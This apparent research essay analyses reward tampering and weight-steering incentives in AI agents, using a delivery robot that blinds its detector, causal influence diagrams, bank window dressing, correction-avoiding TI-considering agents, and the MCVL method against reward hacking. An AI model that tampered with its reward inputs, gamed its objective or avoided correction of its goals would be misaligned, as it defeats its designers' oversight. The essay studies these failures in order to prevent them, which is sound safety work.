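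Everitt and colleagues look for signs of tampering in the relationship between the task-relevant facts and the observation that the reward function receives. Designers expect this relationship to vary somewhat, for instance when a robot turns its head and changes what its camera shows. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the intended range, for example by holding a picture in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so whether this counts as tampering depends on which facts the designers consider relevant.

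Both definitions rule out the clear cases, such as overwriting a caution level or blinding a detector, but someone has to supply the conditions and the range. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that tampering cannot be identified from a standard model of the task, which contains only states, actions, the effects of actions and rewards. When a network has learned the weight rule from data, there may be no list of conditions to consult. The range can also be hard to set. In the wristband example, even an honest robot gives wristbands to a third of the underage guests, so the designer has to tolerate a sign that is right 67% of the time and reject one that is right 50% of the time. The model does not determine where between them the limit should lie.

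The definitions also leave out harmful influence on a cause. If the delivery robot frightens people off the pavement, it has not tampered with anything, because its detector still works and its settings are intact. Everitt and colleagues exclude such cases on purpose, treating them as a fault in what the reward function rewards.

### Identical problems with different answers

Carroll and colleagues argue that the formal structure of a problem may not be enough to settle which influence is legitimate. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially values being shown them at −100, but they turn him into a believer, and he then values it at 100. In another, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired. She values a nudge at −100 in that state, but the nudge energizes her, and she then values nudges at 100, even for times when she will be tired again.

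The states, actions, effects and rewards are identical in the two examples, so any criterion that uses only these must give the same result for both. Yet it is natural to object more to what happens to Bob than to what happens to Diana, although Carroll and colleagues note that nudging her may be paternalistic.

Carroll and colleagues also concede that the argument depends partly on what the models leave out. A fuller description might record how each person was influenced, or what they would think of it on reflection, but the researchers expect this information to be very hard to get. For a robot, the missing facts are often easier to add. Suppose one lever closes a barrier that keeps pedestrians out of the robot's path and another covers its detector. The two levers can look the same in a model that contains only the detector reading and the rewards, but they differ once the model includes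 where the people are. The argument is therefore strongest when the weight variable is a person's state of mind, as it would be for a chatbot that sets its weights by what the user currently cares about.

In the test Carroll and colleagues propose, a policy passes if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function that could come into force. The test does not require anyone to decide which influence is legitimate. In the delivery example, each possible safety weight gives one reward function. If an idle robot scores 0, fast work on an empty street passes, because it earns 2 at the strict weight and 9 at the lenient one. Blinding the detector and working fast among people fails, because the work earns −2 per step at the strict weight.

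The test separates these cases well but is unhelpful in others. For Bob and Diana, only doing nothing passes, so the test rules out both the trainer and the conspiracy theories. It requires a sensible definition of "doing nothing", which Carroll and colleagues admit can be hard to find. A two-wheeled robot that does nothing falls over, and almost any behaviour is better than that. The test also does not count harm that no reward function measures, such as fear among the pedestrians.

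### Banks at the end of the year

Banking regulation is a well-documented human example. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, decided that banks whose failure could damage the global financial system should hold extra capital to absorb losses. Each large bank gets a score based on its share of worldwide activity in areas such as cross-border lending and derivatives. A bank that scores 130 or more must hold extra capital worth at least 1% of its risk-weighted assets. This surcharge rises by half a percentage point at scores of 230, 330 and 430, and by a full percentage point at 530. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would therefore need €5 billion more capital at a score of 230 than at 229.

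The score indicates a bank's importance to the system, and for most of its components the Basel Committee uses figures from a single day, the end of the bank's financial year. A bank that permanently shrinks its derivatives business becomes less important, which is one of the rule's aims. If another bank shrinks its business only briefly around the reporting date, it gets the same reduction in its score but is as important as before for the rest of the year. The two banks may make exactly the same trades in December, and only what they do in January shows whether each has become less important or just lowered its score.

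Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated quarterly systemic importance scores for banks in the European Union from 2014 to 2020. At year-end, the scores of systemically important banks fell by nearly 20 points on average. Without these reductions, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year, and three of them would have joined the list of systemically important banks. Garcia and colleagues put the capital relief at more than €31 billion a year. The reductions are temporary. Pliszka and Schlam, in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that systemically important banks cut their exposures at year-end and rebuilt them early in the new year, in both cases about twice as strongly as other large international banks.

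Banks might shrink in December for other reasons, including taxes, other regulations and their customers' habits. In *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) separated these from the effect of the surcharge using data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared 15 banks that were usually just below a threshold with the other 55, because banks just below a threshold had the most to gain from a small reduction. Before the surcharge took effect in 2016, both groups cut their derivatives by about 5% at year-end compared with the neighbouring quarters. Afterwards, the banks just below a threshold cut much more, by over 20% in 2019, while the others' cuts stayed about the same.

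After adjusting for size, business model and other differences, Naylor and colleagues attribute 8 percentage points of the reduction to the surcharge. This is about €30 trillion a year in notional value (the face value used to calculate payments, not the money at risk), or around half of the total year-end fall. The comparison with earlier years makes this good evidence that the rule caused the behaviour. The evidence is weaker for the last two years, when the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant, and for repos, a form of short-term secured lending.

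The effect should probably be concentrated near thresholds for an artificial agent as well. Where a rule jumps, an agent close to the threshold can get the whole change in weight by slightly changing the variable that sets it. The effect also depends on how easily the agent can change that variable. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022), in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, found larger reductions at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

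A remedy that regulators are considering could also work for robots, at least in part. In 2026, the US Federal Reserve proposed using averages for some indicators that it currently measures on a single date, and making the steps in the surcharge less abrupt. A four-day reduction at year-end lowers a year-end figure by the full amount, but lowers an average over every day of the year by only about a hundredth as much. A robot's designer could base the safety weight on the average detector reading over the past hour. The robot would then gain less from briefly disturbing the detector, but averaging would not help against a robot that permanently blinds it.

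The size of the banks' response does not show how often artificial agents will steer their weights. Banks employ people who can read the published rule and plan for a known date, whereas a trained agent has to discover the incentive during training or work it out. The surcharge is also a cost that regulators impose on a bank, not a weight in the bank's own objective.

Supervisors can also overrule the score. Naylor and colleagues observed that banks just above a threshold cut their derivatives less than banks just below one, possibly because they expected supervisors to move them back above it if they fell below. An agent trained on a fixed formula has no such supervisor unless its designers add one.

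## Finding the incentive in a causal diagram

A robot can lower its safety weight by taking an empty street or by blinding its detector, but the two actions affect the weight through different causal paths. A causal influence diagram shows these paths. It is a graph of a decision problem, with nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, and arrows showing which of these affect which.

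Square nodes stand for decisions. Diamond-shaped utility nodes stand for the rewards whose expected sum the agent maximizes, and round chance nodes stand for everything else, such as a sensor reading. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node means one variable can directly affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision, called an information link, shows what the agent observes when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

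Analysts originally drew influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used them to predict the behaviour of trained systems. In one of its examples, a recommender system chooses posts for a user and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, and posts and opinions both affect clicks, so the diagram has a path from posts through opinions to clicks. The system might get more clicks by showing posts that stir strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. More recently, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applied these diagrams to the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

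### The definition and the criterion

An agent can benefit from a change that it cannot cause. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a chess program that would gain if its opponent resigned immediately but cannot make that happen. An older definition counted this as an incentive, but the instrumental control incentive covers only variables that the agent's decision can affect.

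In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition of an instrumental control incentive by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable X, and the other has all the remaining effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if changing the first copy would change the agent's reward.

In symbols, let U be the total reward, o what the agent observes and d an alternative decision. X_d is the value that X would have taken under d. U(X_d) is the total reward if X takes that value, and whatever depends on X adjusts to it, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is some possible observation o and some alternative d for which

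E(U(X_d) | o) ≠ E(U | o)

where E is the expected value. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that for a single decision, one can check for this incentive by looking at the arrows. A diagram admits the incentive over X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one choice of the functions and probabilities behind the arrows.

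The proof has two halves. If no path runs from the decision to X, then X_d always equals X, so replacing one with the other changes nothing. If no path runs from X to a utility node, the reward is the same whatever value X takes. In both cases the two expected values are equal for any functions and probabilities. The second half needs only one example where they differ when a path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Suppose every variable on that path copies the one before it, so the reward equals the decision, which is either 0 or 1. The best decision is 1, but giving X the value it would have under 0 lowers the reward to 0.

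### One node for the weight variable

The simplest diagram of state-dependent weights has an arrow from the decision to the weight variable z, one from z to the reward, and one directly from the decision to the reward that represents all other effects. Because a path runs from the decision through z to the reward, z meets the criterion. In Huang and colleagues' two-wheeled robot, this path runs from the motor command through tilt to the reward.

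This result is correct but not very informative. Tilt affects both the balance score and β, the weight on balance, so it would meet the criterion even if β were constant. Giving the balance score and β separate nodes solves this problem, because the path from tilt through the balance score exists under any weighting, while the path through β exists only if β depends on tilt.

Using a single node z is a more serious problem for the delivery robot, because taking an empty street and blinding the detector both appear as a path from the decision through z to the reward. The criterion therefore cannot distinguish the influence the designer wants from the influence that defeats the rule.

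### Splitting the node

The solution is to replace z with three nodes: the people present, the detector reading and the weight. The robot's decision affects who is present, because the robot chooses where to work. It also affects the reading directly, because the robot can cover the detector. The people present affect the reading, and they affect the reward because fast work is dangerous only when someone is there. The reading sets the weight, which affects the reward. The decision also affects the reward directly, through the speed of work and the cost of blinding the detector.

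Four directed paths lead from the decision to the reward:

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| decision → reward | The robot works faster and completes more of its task |
| decision → people present → reward | On an empty street, fast work endangers nobody |
| decision → people present → detector reading → weight → reward | On an empty street, the detector correctly reports nobody, so the safety weight falls |
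| decision → detector reading → weight → reward | The robot covers its detector, so the safety weight falls |

The steering path is the one that reaches the detector reading without passing through the people present. An engineer can remove this path by putting the detector where the robot cannot interfere with it, which deletes the arrow from the decision to the reading.

Steering paths differ between designs. If a warehouse robot can overwrite its stored caution level, an arrow runs directly from its decision to that level. If a chatbot's weights depend on the whole conversation, its own replies are part of the weight variable, so the design itself creates the arrow, and moving a sensor cannot remove it.

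The designer still has to use some judgement with the split diagram. Frightening pedestrians off the pavement follows the same paths as taking an empty street, and wiping dirt off the detector follows the steering path. Adding nodes, such as one for whether people left because of the robot, could separate some of these cases.

### The definition applied to the delivery robot

Suppose the robot decides once, for ten steps among people, how fast to work and whether to blind its detector. With the numbers used earlier, its best choice is to blind the detector and work fast, for a return of 65. To apply the definition, we give the reading the value it would have had if the robot had left the detector alone. We keep everything else the same, including the fast work and the 20 that the robot loses for blinding the detector. The safety weight goes back to 0.8 and the return falls to −40, so the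 robot has an instrumental control incentive over the reading. It has no such incentive over the people present, as long as its actions can't change who is there.

Under the definition, a robot that leaves its detector alone can also have the incentive. Over two steps, blinding the detector loses more reward than it gains, so the robot does best to work slowly, for a return of 1.6. If the detector reported nobody and the robot had not incurred the penalty for blinding it, the same slow work would earn 7.2. The definition leaves out this penalty because it affects the reward by another path. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes this kind of incentive from intention, which concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy. The two-step robot has the incentive but does not intend to blind its detector.

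Even in the split diagram, the robot can have an incentive over the reading without gaining from the steering path. Suppose the robot can also go to an empty street without losing any reward. Working fast there for ten steps now gives the best return, 90. If the reading were what it would have been on the crowded street, the return would be 20. The robot therefore has the incentive over the reading, although it never touches the detector.

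Isolating the steering path requires holding the people present fixed and letting the alternative decision change the reading only directly. On the empty street, the detector detects nobody whether or not the robot covers it, so the return stays at 90. For the robot that blinds its detector in a crowd, the return falls from 65 to −40 in the same comparison. Path-specific objectives, which count only effects along chosen paths, use this kind of comparison.

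### Limits of the diagram

A missing path rules out the incentive, because that half of the proof holds for any functions and probabilities. A path shows only that the incentive may exist. For example, if safety and the task scored the same at every step, changing the weights would not change the reward, but the diagram would still have all its arrows. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues therefore hold that a diagram can establish only the absence of such an incentive.

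A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. The robot does best to go to the empty street if the penalty for getting there is less than 25, and to stay in the crowd and blind its detector if the penalty is more, but the diagram is the same in both cases.

The criterion applies to a single decision, but most agents make many. One can treat the whole policy as one decision, but this hides which step the incentive belongs to. One can also analyse each action separately and assume that the others follow a fixed policy, as *MONA* (2025) does. At each action, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. The paper's alternative scores each action by its immediate reward and an approval score, so the agent has an incentive to influence only those two scores and the next state. A delivery robot trained this way would have no incentive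 to influence its weights in later steps. It could still gain from blinding the detector if this changed the weight in time to affect the immediate reward.

The tampering paper explains that if every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative. Suppose the delivery robot's weights are fixed and it wipes its detector in the morning so that it knows when to slow down later. The path from the wiping to the reward runs through the detector reading and the robot's later choice of speed. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws a similar distinction in an example with an activity tracker, where the incentive over the tracker's firmware is for information and the incentive over the user's physical activity is for direct control. If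 the detector reading also sets the delivery robot's weights, one path bypasses the robot's later actions, and the robot may gain from a false reading as well as from an accurate one.

Analysing one decision alone can also miss an incentive. In actor-critic training, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) scores them. The actor's objective is the critic's score, so its diagram has a path from the action to the score that doesn't pass through the state of the world. But training adjusts the critic to predict the actual reward, so, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out, the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state. DDPG, one of the algorithms used to train the two-wheeled robot, is an actor-critic method. A diagram of its actor alone would have no path through tilt, although tilt affects the reward that the critic learns to predict. A missing path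 is reliable evidence that there is no incentive only if no other part of the system adapts in a way that restores the connection.

The result also depends on the assumptions of whoever drew the graph. An engineer who assumes that the robot cannot reach its detector will leave out the arrow from the decision to the reading. Applying the criterion will then reveal no steering path, even if the robot can reach the detector. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that many arrows follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. These include the arrow from the reading to the weight, but the arrow from the decision to the reading depends on what the robot can do, which the designer may not know in advance.

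### Comparison with an agent that does nothing

Carroll and colleagues define incentives for influence without a graph. An objective creates such an incentive if, under every optimal policy, the reward function changes differently over time than it would if the agent always did nothing. When the delivery robot has ten steps and cannot leave the crowd, it has an incentive under both definitions. Its best policy lowers its safety weight to 0.1, but the weight would stay at 0.8 if the robot did nothing.

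The definitions disagree when influence is only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues describe an objective that rewards an agent only for acting at random. Random actions may also change the reward function being tracked. For instance, a robot that moves its arm at random might cover its detector. If this happens under every optimal policy, there is an incentive for influence under their definition. But there is no instrumental control incentive, because the detector doesn't affect the reward for randomness.

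Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because side effects can also do harm. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a variable stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Removing an agent's incentive over a variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is stable, and they describe proving stability as an open problem. So a designer who has removed the steering path must still check whether the robot disturbs its detector by accident.

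With the two-step delivery robot, the disagreement is reversed. The robot leaves its detector alone, so its weights are the same as if it had done nothing, and it has no incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition. It does have an instrumental control incentive, because a detector report that nobody is there would be worth 5.6 to it. This second result is a useful warning, since with a third step the robot would do best to blind the detector.

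The two-wheeled robot falls over if it does nothing, so any policy that keeps it upright changes how its weights evolve. Carroll and colleagues' definition would therefore count ordinary balancing as influence. The path criterion also flags tilt, but if the diagram has separate nodes for the balance score and the weight β, a designer can at least calculate how much of the robot's gain from a change in tilt comes through β.

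## Judging future states by the weights in force now

Moving a sensor out of the agent's reach can stop the agent from steering its weights through that sensor. A stored setting often can't be moved out of reach, because the agent's own software has to read and update it. The designer can instead make the agent score every possible future with the weights it has now, even if its weights would be different by then. This is current-weight evaluation, a form of what the literature calls current-reward-function optimization.

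An ordinary agent deciding at step k adds up R(sₜ; θₜ) over future steps t, where sₜ is the state at step t and θₜ is the set of weights in force at that step. An agent using current-weight evaluation adds up R(sₜ; θₖ) instead. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their goal.

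*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a chess program that types its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its goal with a function that always returns 1, the highest possible score. Typing the command is better than any chess move if the program values the future by the goal it will have then, but useless if it values the future by its present goal, because the command doesn't win games.

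### Rocks, diamonds and a user who corrects mistakes

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the two stored weights initially reward rocks, although the designers want diamonds. The agent can flip each weight by stepping on the floor tile for that weight. The user stands next to the agent's starting point. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user sets the weights to 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

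Under current-weight evaluation, the agent at first scores every plan with the weights that reward rocks. Setting both weights to 1, as an ordinary reward maximizer does, adds nothing to a plan's score, so the agent no longer has that reason to step on the floor tiles. But a change of weights still affects what the agent does afterwards. It might push rocks into the goal area, then push them out again to make room for diamonds once the user has corrected its weights. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to plan when its weights may change.

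A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow its later weights. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do under each possible setting of the weights. It scores the outcomes with the weights it has now. It expects that crossing the user's tile would make it gather diamonds, which scores badly under its present weights. Its best plan is to walk around the user, stay off the floor tiles and gather rocks.

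A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present weights would also govern its later actions. It finds the best plan under those weights, takes the first action, and then plans again with whatever weights it has then. It expects that walking around the user would only delay collecting rocks, so it takes the direct route across the user's tile, where its weights are corrected, and then gathers diamonds instead.

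The TI-ignoring agent does what the designers want, but only because the user is in its path. It has no reason to avoid or seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on gathering rocks. It can also change its weights by accident, since it would cross one of the floor tiles if the tile lay on the shortest route to a rock.

Earlier theory favoured the TI-considering agent. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not modify its own utility function if it judges modifications by its current values and makes only those that are strict improvements. The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues extends this result from one optimal policy to essentially all of them. It concludes that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and judges them by its current utility function.

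That conclusion addresses the worry that a capable agent will swap its goal for a trivial one, and it is reassuring if the present goal is right. In the grid, the present weights are wrong, and the TI-considering agent protects them anyway. Everitt and colleagues therefore say in the tampering paper that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the weights from accidents or to let the user change them.

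### Three assumptions

Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-considering agent can have only one reason to influence its weights, which is to preserve them, and that a TI-ignoring agent has none. The result for TI-considering agents depends on three assumptions, and the result for TI-ignoring agents depends on only the first and third.

- **The weights are private.** They affect the world only through the agent's own actions. This fails if others can read them. An agent might then change its weights to convince others that it will cooperate. For example, if a gate opened only for robots with a high caution level, a robot could gain by raising its level to get through.
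- **The weights carry no information about how the world will behave.** If they do, a TI-considering agent may alter them to learn something, for instance from how the user reacts. A TI-ignoring agent avoids this problem because it plans as if it would never observe its later weights.
- **The reward for a future step depends on the state at that step, not on the weights stored at that step.** This fails if the designer adds a bonus for having a high caution level, because the agent can then earn the bonus by raising the number.

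A designer might want to break the third assumption by penalizing every change to the weights. The 2016 paper argues that this penalty is unnecessary and could also deter useful self-modifications, such as a rewrite that makes the agent compute faster but leaves its behavior essentially unchanged.

### Freezing the rule or freezing the number

These results assume a clear division between the state of the world and the stored parameters of the reward function. The division is less clear for the delivery robot, whose safety weight is 0.8 when its detector reports people and 0.1 when it reports nobody. The robot has both a rule, w(z), and the weight that the rule currently produces, and the designer could freeze either one.

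Suppose the robot scores every imagined future with its present rule. A blinded detector reads "nobody" in those futures, so blinding the detector still scores 65 over ten steps, compared with 8 for leaving it alone. Scoring this way removes any gain from rewriting the rule, but the robot can get the same benefit by changing the detector's reading.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about people whose preferences change. Including a person's preferences in the state and using a single reward function that depends on them does not by itself avoid the difficulty. The most straightforward function of this kind scores each step by the preferences in force at that step, and that objective creates the incentive for influence.

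Now suppose the robot scores every imagined future with the safety weight it has when it decides. The table gives the robot's predicted return for ten steps among people, including the penalty of 20 for blinding the detector.

| Method | Deciding on an empty street: leave detector alone | Deciding on an empty street: blind it | Deciding in the crowd: leave detector alone | Deciding in the crowd: blind it |
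|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen rule | 8 | 65 | 8 | 65 |
| Frozen number, TI-ignoring | 85 | 65 | 8 | −12 |
| Frozen number, TI-considering | 36 | 65 | 8 | −40 |

The TI-ignoring robot never gains by blinding its detector, so scoring future states at the current safety weight removes the incentive to steer that weight. But the robot's prediction of 85 is wrong. On the empty street, it scores the future at a safety weight of 0.1, so it plans to enter the crowd at full speed and keep working fast. Once the detector reports people, the weight rises to 0.8 and the robot replans to work slowly. If it can slow down immediately, the bad plan does little harm, but if it needs three steps to brake, it spends those steps moving fast among people.

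The robot also chooses its routes badly. At a weight of 0.1, fast work scores 9 per step on an empty street and 8.5 in a crowd, so the robot would give up at most 5 in reward to avoid ten steps in the crowd. With a frozen rule and a detector it could not reach, it would give up to 82, because it would expect only 0.8 per step in the crowd. Freezing the weight removes the incentive to blind the detector, but it also removes most of the incentive to stay away from people, an incentive the designer wanted.

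The TI-ignoring robot can go back and forth between the two streets. Suppose the crowded street offers 1 extra task reward per step and moving between the streets is free. On the empty street, the robot scores fast work in the crowd at 9.4 and fast work on the empty street at 9, so it moves to the crowd. There its weight rises to 0.8. It now scores slow work in the crowd at 1 and fast work on the empty street at 2, so it moves back.

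The TI-considering robot foresees that it will slow down in the crowd, but it still has an incentive to blind its detector. At its present weight of 0.1, slow work scores 3.6 per step and fast work 8.5, so slowing down would lower its score by 4.9 per step. If it blinds the detector before it enters the crowd, it keeps this lenient weight, and by the fifth step the total gain exceeds the penalty of 20 for blinding the detector.

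If the same robot is already in the crowd, it has the opposite incentive. At a weight of 0.8, it would give up to 28 over ten steps to keep the detector working, because a failure would make it work fast, which scores −2 per step instead of 0.8. A robot that starts work in an empty depot has the lenient weight at first, so it has a reason to disable the detector before it meets anyone.

### Basing the weights on the agent's beliefs

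Everitt and colleagues treat a blinded detector as a separate problem, in which the agent leaves the reward function alone but tampers with its input. One of their remedies, which they credit to *Model-based Utility Functions*, is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. They illustrate it with another version of the grid, where the agent sees only nearby tiles and can put fake diamonds in its field of view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A reward function that counts diamonds in the image rewards the fakes too. But the agent can later clear its view, so it has to track where the real diamonds are to predict what it will see, and a reward function can use that information.

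For the delivery robot, w would depend on the robot's estimate of whether people are nearby. If the robot saw the crowd and then covered its detector, it would still estimate that people were there, and its safety weight would stay near 0.8. The method works less well if the robot covers the detector before it has seen anyone, because it can then base the estimate only on general knowledge, such as how often that street is busy.

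The reward function also has to interpret the robot's internal estimates correctly. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which one predictive model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the robot switches models, the same reward function encourages the opposite behaviour. The robot therefore has to score imagined futures with its present predictive model, and the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring planning arises again. A TI-considering robot may have a reason to prevent updates to its model, while a TI-ignoring robot has no reason to influence them if the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

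### When early values persist

Carroll and colleagues criticize a stricter method, which scores every step by the preferences a person had at the start, even after those preferences have changed. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when an AI system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the system will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning Bob's preferences from time to time may not help, because as long as the system keeps him a believer, he will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

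An agent using this method can still change the initial preferences, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he will not pursue it unless his AI assistant motivates him. Judged by his initial ambition, the best policy is to encourage him indefinitely. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and values each further step of it at −10, but the assistant continues to encourage him because his initial preferences still set its reward. His preferences change because the assistant gives him what he originally wanted, though it has no incentive to change them for its own sake.

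Both problems have counterparts in the delivery example. A robot that kept its initial weight of 0.1 all day would work fast in every crowd. If a robot enters a crowd because its present weight is low, entering raises that weight, just as Derek's assistant changes his preferences by satisfying them.

Current-weight evaluation is less rigid, because the agent scores each new plan with its latest weights. Carroll and colleagues note that it is essentially the same as TI-ignoring planning. Under this method, the assistant motivates Derek while he is ambitious and stops once he dislikes being a poet. The system would also stop showing Bob conspiracy theories if he lost interest in them, but it keeps showing them as long as he believes in them, and this keeps him a believer. Updating the weights at each step prevents lock-in only if something other than the agent can change them.

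### A training method that checks new experiences

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turned the idea into a practical training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's values change through the experiences it learns from. If it finds a switch that makes rocks pay well, it stores the experience, trains on it and comes to value rocks. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) treats each new experience as a proposed change of values:

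1. The agent acts and compares the reward it receives with the prediction of a learned reward model. If the two nearly agree, it stores the experience and trains as usual.
2. If they disagree, it makes two copies of itself and gives both the same amount of further training (5,000 updates in the standard gridworld settings). One copy learns from the new experience and the other does not.
3. It simulates both copies from the same starting states and scores them with its present reward model, adding its present estimate of what the final state is worth.
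4. It keeps the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise, it discards the experience and resets the environment.

Like TI-considering planning, MCVL predicts how a changed agent would act and judges the result by the agent's current values. But it controls only what the agent learns from, and an ordinary learning algorithm still chooses the actions.

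The reward model needs initial data in which the agent never exploits false rewards. For four gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues collected this data in versions that lacked the exploitable feature. For three simulated robots, they used random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the false reward. In their version of rocks and diamonds, each diamond earns 1 and each rock loses 1, but a switch makes each rock appear to earn 10. In one of the robot tasks, an arm that should reach for a target gets a bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps, as if it were pressing a hidden button.

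Opryshko and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds. The ordinary algorithms exploited the false rewards, but in all seven environments MCVL performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which did almost as well. They froze the reward model after training it on the initial data, then trained the agent on the model's predictions and let it store every experience. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven environments, including rocks and diamonds, where the agent could change a stored weight with a switch.

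The check on new experiences clearly helped in one gridworld, where the shortest path crosses a cell that carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always there in the initial data but only half the time later. With the frozen reward model, nine of the ten runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward, while MCVL performed about as well as the agents trained on the true reward.

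In the gridworld most like the blinded detector, the agent has to water tomatoes, and a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. MCVL prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a model of the environment that tracked the real tomatoes. A frozen rule does not protect an agent that applies its present values to a false model of the world.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's estimate of true return is within ε for both copies, accepting a single experience lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it. This guarantee can be weak. With their standard discount factor of 0.95 and simulations of 30 steps, an error of 0.05 per step in the reward model alone allows a loss of about 1.6 in return. The guarantee also doesn't limit the total loss over many accepted experiences.

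They report several practical failures as well:

- When the simulations were too short, a copy that stayed put and collected false reward could outscore one that had to cross low-reward states to reach its goal.
- In rocks and diamonds, once a rock was in the goal area, neither copy could remove it, so comparisons from that point always came out the same. Opryshko and colleagues solved this by starting the comparison from the environment's initial state.
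- Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten, a purely visual change, made the method less consistent at detecting harmful experiences.
- With no initial data, the method did no better than the ordinary algorithm.
- On the simulated robots, training took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long.

Opryshko and colleagues also warn that a poor initial reward model can entrench bad preferences, a form of lock-in. Suppose the delivery robot learned its reward model only on empty streets, and the model predicts a reward of about 9 for fast work everywhere. In its first crowd, the robot works fast and receives a reward of −2. Learning from this would make it slow down in crowds, but its current model predicts a reward of only 3.6 for slow work, so MCVL would discard the experience and the robot would keep working fast among people.

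The experiments don't show how likely this is, because none of the seven environments includes a legitimate change of weights. In one variant, the method accepted a new reward of 5 that was compatible with the original task. A stricter safety weight is harder to accept, because the behaviour it requires scores worse under the old weights.

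## Setting the weights by facts the agent cannot change

An agent that plans as if its present weights would always apply has no reason to change them, but it also fails to prepare for weights that are about to change. Everitt and colleagues describe an approach that lets an agent plan for changes without gaining from them. In this approach, a fact outside the agent's control determines the right weights, and the agent can only learn more about it.

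The approach suits systems that estimate their weights from evidence, but the agent often helps to produce that evidence. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* gives the example of a bot that guards the private parts of a forum. It earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter, and users prove this right by knowing the password, so the bot can earn more by telling people the password. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a more ambitious design by the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, in which a neural network would compute a reward from the agent's interactions with its user and surroundings. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and step counts. The agent's conversation with the user would then be part of the evidence that sets the weights.

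The probabilities an agent assigns to its possible objectives act like weights on those objectives. If an agent thinks two reward functions are equally likely to be the right one, and it will learn nothing more about which is right, its best policy is the same as if each had a weight of one half (*Probabilities, weights, sums*, 2020). An agent that can change its own beliefs about the right objective can therefore influence its weights.

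### Unriggable and uninfluenceable

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, start from the history h, the full record of what an agent does and observes in one episode. A learning process gives each candidate reward function R a probability P(R | h) for every history. The expected reward function is

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) R

where the sum runs over all candidates. With two candidates, this is just a weighted sum, pR₁ + (1 − p)R₂.

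Let hₘ be the history so far and π the policy that the agent follows from now on. The process is unriggable if, for every hₘ, the average

Σ P(h | hₘ, π) e(h)

is the same for every π, where the sum runs over the ways the episode could end. This average then has a definite value in the middle of an episode, which we can write as e(hₘ). Suppose the agent now takes some action and observes the result. The average of e over the possible results must equal e(hₘ), because taking that action is the first step of some policy, and every policy gives the same average. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. A gambler's wealth is one if all the bets are fair. Evidence may move a weight from 0.5 to 0 or to 1, but no action can raise or lower the weight on average.

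In a riggable process, the expected reward function midway through an episode depends on what the agent will do next. According to *Reward function learning: the learning process*, the agent therefore generally has to wait until the end of the episode to assess any single action, which rules out common training methods such as Q-learning.

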